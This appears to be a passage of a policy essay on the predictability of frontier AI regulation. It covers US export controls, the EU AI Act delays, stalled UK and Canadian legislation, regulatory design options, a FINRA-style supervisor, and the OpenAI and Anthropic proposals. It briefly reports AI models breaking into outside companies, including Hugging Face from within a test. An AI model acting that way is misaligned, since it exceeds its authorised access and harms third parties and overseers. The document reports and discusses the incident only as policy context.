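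Now suppose restrictions depend largely on politics, or on who happens to report a flaw, so that spending 30 lowers the chance of a restriction only from 40% to 25%. The developer would pay 30 to cut its expected loss by 15, so it would do better to spend nothing.

To a developer, June 2026 probably looked more like that lottery than a strict but vague standard, since weeks of joint testing had not protected Anthropic. Developers have other reasons to be careful, including lawsuits and their reputations, but unpredictable officials probably gave them little additional reason.

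### Statutes can change too

Colorado postponed its AI law and then replaced it, and New York rewrote the RAISE Act three months after the governor signed it. Still, legislatures revise laws slowly and in public. The European Union took eight months to postpone parts of its AI law, whereas Anthropic had to act on the Commerce Department's letter the same evening.

The "only" in the second premise is too strong, because CAISI's voluntary testing survived the change of president that ended Biden's mandatory reporting. But no developer could have counted on that in advance, as a credible commitment would have allowed.

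A statute can also be in place for years and still leave companies unsure what it requires. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Fatima Faisal Khan, 2026), a critique of OpenAI's proposals for federal law, gives the example of the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. Four years after Congress passed it, the incidents companies must report still had no settled definition. A law on "critical safety incidents" in AI could easily have the same problem.

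### The cost of a wrong rule

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains why Anthropic did not push for binding safety rules sooner. He cites Friedrich Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs well. He also cites the Collingridge dilemma, that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. In 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected serious dangers but could not say what form they would take or how to test for them. A detailed law might have demanded pointless paperwork and missed the real risks, so the company supported disclosure laws, which would produce evidence for better rules later.

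By June 2026 Amodei thought the evidence had arrived, mainly Mythos's hacking ability. But in the same essay he suggests that the most powerful systems may soon need controls more like those on nuclear materials than those on aircraft. If he is right, a statute written for today's models may soon become inadequate too. He proposes legislating for present dangers and laying the groundwork for stricter rules, which makes sense only if Congress can revise the statute faster than it passed the original.

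Waiting also has drawbacks. Nat Purser, of an institute that wants mandatory audits of frontier developers, told the Associated Press that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

Early rules may also favour companies that are already large. When Anthropic published its own proposals, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted renewed accusations that the company wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. Khan compares OpenAI's audits and pre-release tests to a tollbooth that start-ups meet as they try to reach the frontier. Revenue thresholds postpone these requirements for start-ups but don't remove them. But the alternative to early rules in 2026 was a classified threshold and private meetings in Washington, which favour incumbents at least as much.

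### Rules written after an incident

The prediction about panic has a mixed record. The June export controls fit it well. But the hacking of outside companies by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models was much more alarming, and Trump responded to it in September with a pledge that has no penalties.

The AI Kill Switch Act is a better example of how easily a rule can miss the event that prompted it. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only incidents that occur outside structured testing and involve systems offered to third parties. The break-in began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might well not have applied to it. The sponsors may have drafted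 most of the text before the disclosure, and Congress could fix the gap.

An early statute would not rule out a panicked response by officials. They could still use export controls, as they probably could even under the FRONTIER Act.

### The European Union: early law, late standards

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties were to start in stages until August 2027. In July 2026, six days before one of the largest stages was due to start, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect and moved some of the dates. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) give the new timetable.

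| Rules | Original start | Start as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| The European Commission's power to fine their developers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products, such as medical devices and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

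The rules that matter most to frontier developers are the ones for general-purpose models, and those started on time. For these few companies, the EU's experience therefore supports early legislation more than headlines about the delay implied. They still face some uncertainty about coverage because, as CSIS notes, the EU can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk. They also have little basis for predicting enforcement, since the power to fine is only four months old. The omnibus also gave the Commission's AI Office the power to carry out inspections and to charge companies up to 5% of average daily turnover for as long as certain violations continue.

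The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the omnibus, attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and designating national authorities. Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* supports this explanation, reporting that the Commission missed its own deadline of 2 February 2026 for explaining which systems are high-risk and that several countries had not yet named an enforcement body. A change of leadership does not explain the postponement. Ursula von der Leyen headed the Commission both when it proposed the AI Act and when it proposed the delay, although elections in 2024 had moved the European Parliament to the right.

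Politics probably contributed too. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* mentions concerns from Washington and lobbying by large American and European technology companies. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, denied that the EU was backing down. The lobbyists would have had a much weaker case if the standards had been ready.

Borg Bugeja's *Digital Omnibus On AI Proposal* (2026) explains that the Commission first proposed a conditional start, under which the duties would have begun six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards and guidance were available, and no later than the dates in the table. ICTRecht's *The Digital Omnibus for AI is here* reports that the member states and Parliament rejected this and kept only the final dates. A company now knows when it must comply, but may reach that day without the standards it needs. Under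 the conditional start, it would probably have had the standards but only six or twelve months' notice of the date.

Legal 500 advises companies not to expect another extension. Some will be tempted to ignore this advice because the August 2026 date was also fixed before it was extended. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the EU delayed its excessive demands on high-risk systems without reducing them. If enough governments come to agree, they will have a reason to reopen the law before December 2027.

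### Britain and Canada: promised laws

In July 2024 Britain's new Labour government said it would seek to legislate for developers of the most powerful AI models. Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech*, an opinion piece from spring 2026, says that a draft bill expected by the end of 2024 and a consultation expected in late 2025 never appeared. The government's plans for the new session of Parliament, announced in May 2026, included no AI bill. According to Mondaq's *King's Speech 2026* (2026), the closest measure was a power to create "sandboxes", where companies can test products under controlled conditions.

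Andy Burnham has since become prime minister. The delay began before he took office, so he cannot have caused it, but in September Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* found no progress under him either. A backbench Labour MP has introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, but backbench bills rarely pass without government support. The opinion piece attributes the delay to a "wait and see" attitude that persisted within one government.

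On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced changes to a cybersecurity bill already in Parliament. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the changes would cover loss of control over AI and the reporting of serious incidents and near misses. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, the policy lead at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, criticised the announcement for containing no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers.

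For more than two years, the best forecast has been that British frontier AI law would not change soon. The lack of a statute also left Britain less able to insist on testing when the Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the United States from seeing new frontier models. Narayan announced in the same speech that Britain's AI Security Institute had resumed testing them. A British law could have made testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, though developers might then have launched there late or not at all.

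In Canada, a change of leadership ended an attempt to pass an AI law. The government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger bill. That bill was still in committee on 6 January 2025, when Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign as prime minister and Parliament was prorogued, which ended the session and killed the bill. Trudeau's successor, Mark Carney, appointed an AI minister, Evan Solomon, who said in June 2025 that he wanted less emphasis on regulation.

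Even so, the bill had been in Parliament for two and a half years, and one with wider support would probably have passed before Trudeau left. Passing the bill would not have settled much immediately, because it mainly regulated "high-impact" systems and left the definition of that term to later regulations. A company that watched only for elections would have anticipated the Canadian shift but missed the other two.

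### Designs that allow for revision

A legislature can make some parts of a law hard to change and others easy. The table compares five designs on the five questions about a rule: what it says, when it binds, whom and what it covers, how officials enforce it and how long it lasts.

| Design | What it helps a developer predict | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria and deadlines | What the rule says, when it binds and, if the criteria include a threshold, whom it covers | How strictly officials apply the criteria, and how long they last |
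| Sunset clause | The date when the rule will lapse unless the legislature renews it | Whether it will be renewed, and in what form. The other four questions are unaffected |
| Safe harbour | How officials or courts will treat a company that meets the conditions | When the rule binds, whom it covers, how long it lasts, and what happens to a company that narrowly misses the conditions |
| Threshold an agency may update | Whom the rule covers until the next revision, and when a revision would start if notice is compulsory | Coverage after that, as well as content and enforcement. The statute as a whole may last longer |
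| Industry-funded supervisor | The tests and the length of a review, if it publishes them | Enforcement and duration, unless a statute backs it |

Criteria and deadlines work best together. In early December, Trump's Super Intelligence Force told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). That deadline is of limited help to developers unless officials also explain what the auditors must check.

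A deadline for officials also needs a rule for what happens when they miss it. OpenAI would let the developer release its model. Khan objects that review would then be weakest when reviewers were busiest, and suggests a limited extension instead. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a recent period in which companies released six models in three months. If CAISI could complete one review every 20 days, it would finish four in that time, and the other two models could be released unreviewed. An extension would delay those releases, but it would also need a fixed length, or developers would again not know when they could release their models.

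A sunset clause forces the legislature to reconsider a rule, which is useful if the rule may become outdated. But uncertainty grows as the date approaches, and if Congress is deadlocked that year, the rule expires even if no one wanted it to. A compulsory review avoids this because the rule stays in force while legislators argue. The review is safer for a developer that has already paid to comply, though an opponent of the rule would prefer the sunset clause.

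A safe harbour protects a company from a penalty or lawsuit if it has taken specified steps. It is the most direct remedy for uncertain enforcement, but it weakens the incentive to deal with dangers those steps don't cover. OpenAI opposes "blanket" safe harbours, and Anthropic does not want compliance with federal rules to protect a company from state liability law. Both positions are a little surprising, since the companies want predictability. Narrower protection is easier to defend. For example, Lau and colleagues describe a bipartisan bill, introduced in July, that would clarify how antitrust law applies when developers share information about the risks of their models.

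Updatable thresholds address the worry that definitions will become outdated as technology changes, but an agency that can revise a threshold could also use that power to target a particular developer. Congress can limit this risk by requiring the agency to give notice, take public comment and explain its reasons, and by capping the size of each change. If an agency could lower a threshold of 10²⁶ operations by at most a factor of ten, with a year's notice, a developer training a model with 5 × 10²⁴ operations would know that the next revision could not cover that model.

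### A supervisor modelled on FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that supervises American stockbrokers. The brokers pay for it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, oversees it.

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed something similar for frontier AI. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes a body funded by the developers, with a majority of independent experts on its board. The body would test models for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them to be sold in the United States. The rules would cover open and closed models from any country but exempt start-ups and academic systems.

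The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI praised Hassabis's plan within about a day. Three days after he published it, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar one, under which the new regulator would report to the SEC. Eastland and Cook, in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models*, write that Bessent's plan was partly a response to companies' complaints about ad hoc decisions. Trump had not reviewed it at the time, and in September he chose the White House Accord instead.

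A specialist body could update its tests faster than Congress could amend a law, and could pay salaries that CAISI can't. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argued that the body's success would depend on design choices. The most important one is probably its legal basis. FINRA can discipline brokers because federal law requires most of them to join, and it generally needs the SEC's approval to change its rules. Without a similar statute, an AI body could publish excellent tests but couldn't discipline a developer that ignored them. Hassabis hoped that developers would value the prestige of having their models tested, but that is unlikely to stop a company from releasing a model it badly wants to sell.

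FINRA supervises about 3,000 firms, so no single one has much influence over its budget. There are only about five American frontier developers. If they paid equal shares and one withdrew in protest, the supervisor would lose about a fifth of its income. Each developer would also be helping to set the tests for its closest rivals.

*Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) uses the history of finance to argue that industry bodies can do a narrow job but cannot replace public oversight. TechCentral reports the opposite worry, that the plan would leave the government in control and make that control easier to exercise. Putting the body under the SEC might not help, since a president can probably dismiss SEC commissioners after *Trump v. Slaughter*. The plan also has no clear way to make Chinese developers submit their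 models.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic proposed

OpenAI and Anthropic both published proposals for federal law in June 2026, before the export controls on Anthropic. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) came out on 2 June, the day Trump signed his order on voluntary review. Anthropic (2026) released its *Advanced AI Framework* eight days later.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
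| Which developers or models are covered? | The most capable models, with no threshold given | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and have over $500 million in annual AI revenue or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research |
| Who tests the models? | CAISI before release, once it has the capacity, plus certified private assessors | The developer, with at least one independent evaluator within six months of the law's passage |
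| Can the government block a model? | No, CAISI only recommends changes | Yes, or it can deter release through fines |
| What limits officials? | A legal deadline, after which the developer may release the model | A list of violations, equal treatment of similar models, and the courts |
| What happens to state laws? | Congress displaces those on the same frontier risks | They stand unless federal rules are at least as strong as Anthropic's proposals, and then Congress displaces only those on the same functions |

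OpenAI's plan would make launch dates easier to predict, since a developer would know the longest possible delay and could not be refused permission to launch. It would also move testing to civilian officials. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) contrasts this with the leading role that Trump's order gave the NSA.

The plan is vaguer about the duties themselves. Khan notes that it never defines "severe risk", which several of the duties depend on, and that there is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement. OpenAI wants CAISI to work out the measurements with the developers. Whoever designs the measurements will decide in practice what counts as dangerous, so the companies would have a good deal of influence over a nominally public standard. Khan also asks why the plan relies on a new market of private assessors when government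 staff could test the models of about five companies.

Her most serious objection, which is much like ARI's to the FRONTIER Act, is that state laws could lapse before the federal replacement works. OpenAI does say that preemption should come with the federal framework "in place", but that could mean the day the law passes or the day CAISI can enforce it, which might be years later.

Anthropic's plan is clearer about whom it covers and would give officials more power. It tries to make that power predictable by barring the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. The agency could act only if the developer itself or an independent evaluator assessed the risk of catastrophe as significant, or if the developer skipped a required report, used an unsuitable evaluator, or gave the evaluator too little time or access.

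Two days after Anthropic published this, the Commerce Department restricted its models based on a report from Amazon's researchers. Under Anthropic's rules that report would probably not have been enough, because Amazon has invested in Anthropic and evaluators cannot have a financial interest in the developer. This rule would have protected Anthropic from a hasty decision, but it would also have delayed a justified one if the flaw had been as serious as David Sacks thought.

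Anthropic's framework leaves the hardest choice, how to enforce the rules, to legislators. Its options include letting the agency impose penalties itself and requiring it to ask a court, and legislators can combine them as they like. A developer therefore couldn't tell from the framework what enforcement would be like. Deciding what counts as "significant risk" also takes judgement, as does applying the FRONTIER Act's standard.

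Congress has since moved closer to Anthropic's position on blocking models. Hashim and colleagues describe three bills under consideration in early December: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a House draft called the SAFE AI Act, which is separate from Senator Warner's bill of that name. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would displace stronger state laws. Schiff's bill would require approval before every release of an advanced model. The House draft has a Republican sponsor and would put government evaluators inside the companies. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. For most of that time, a developer could be ordered to halt a model without any federal safety standard to check it against.
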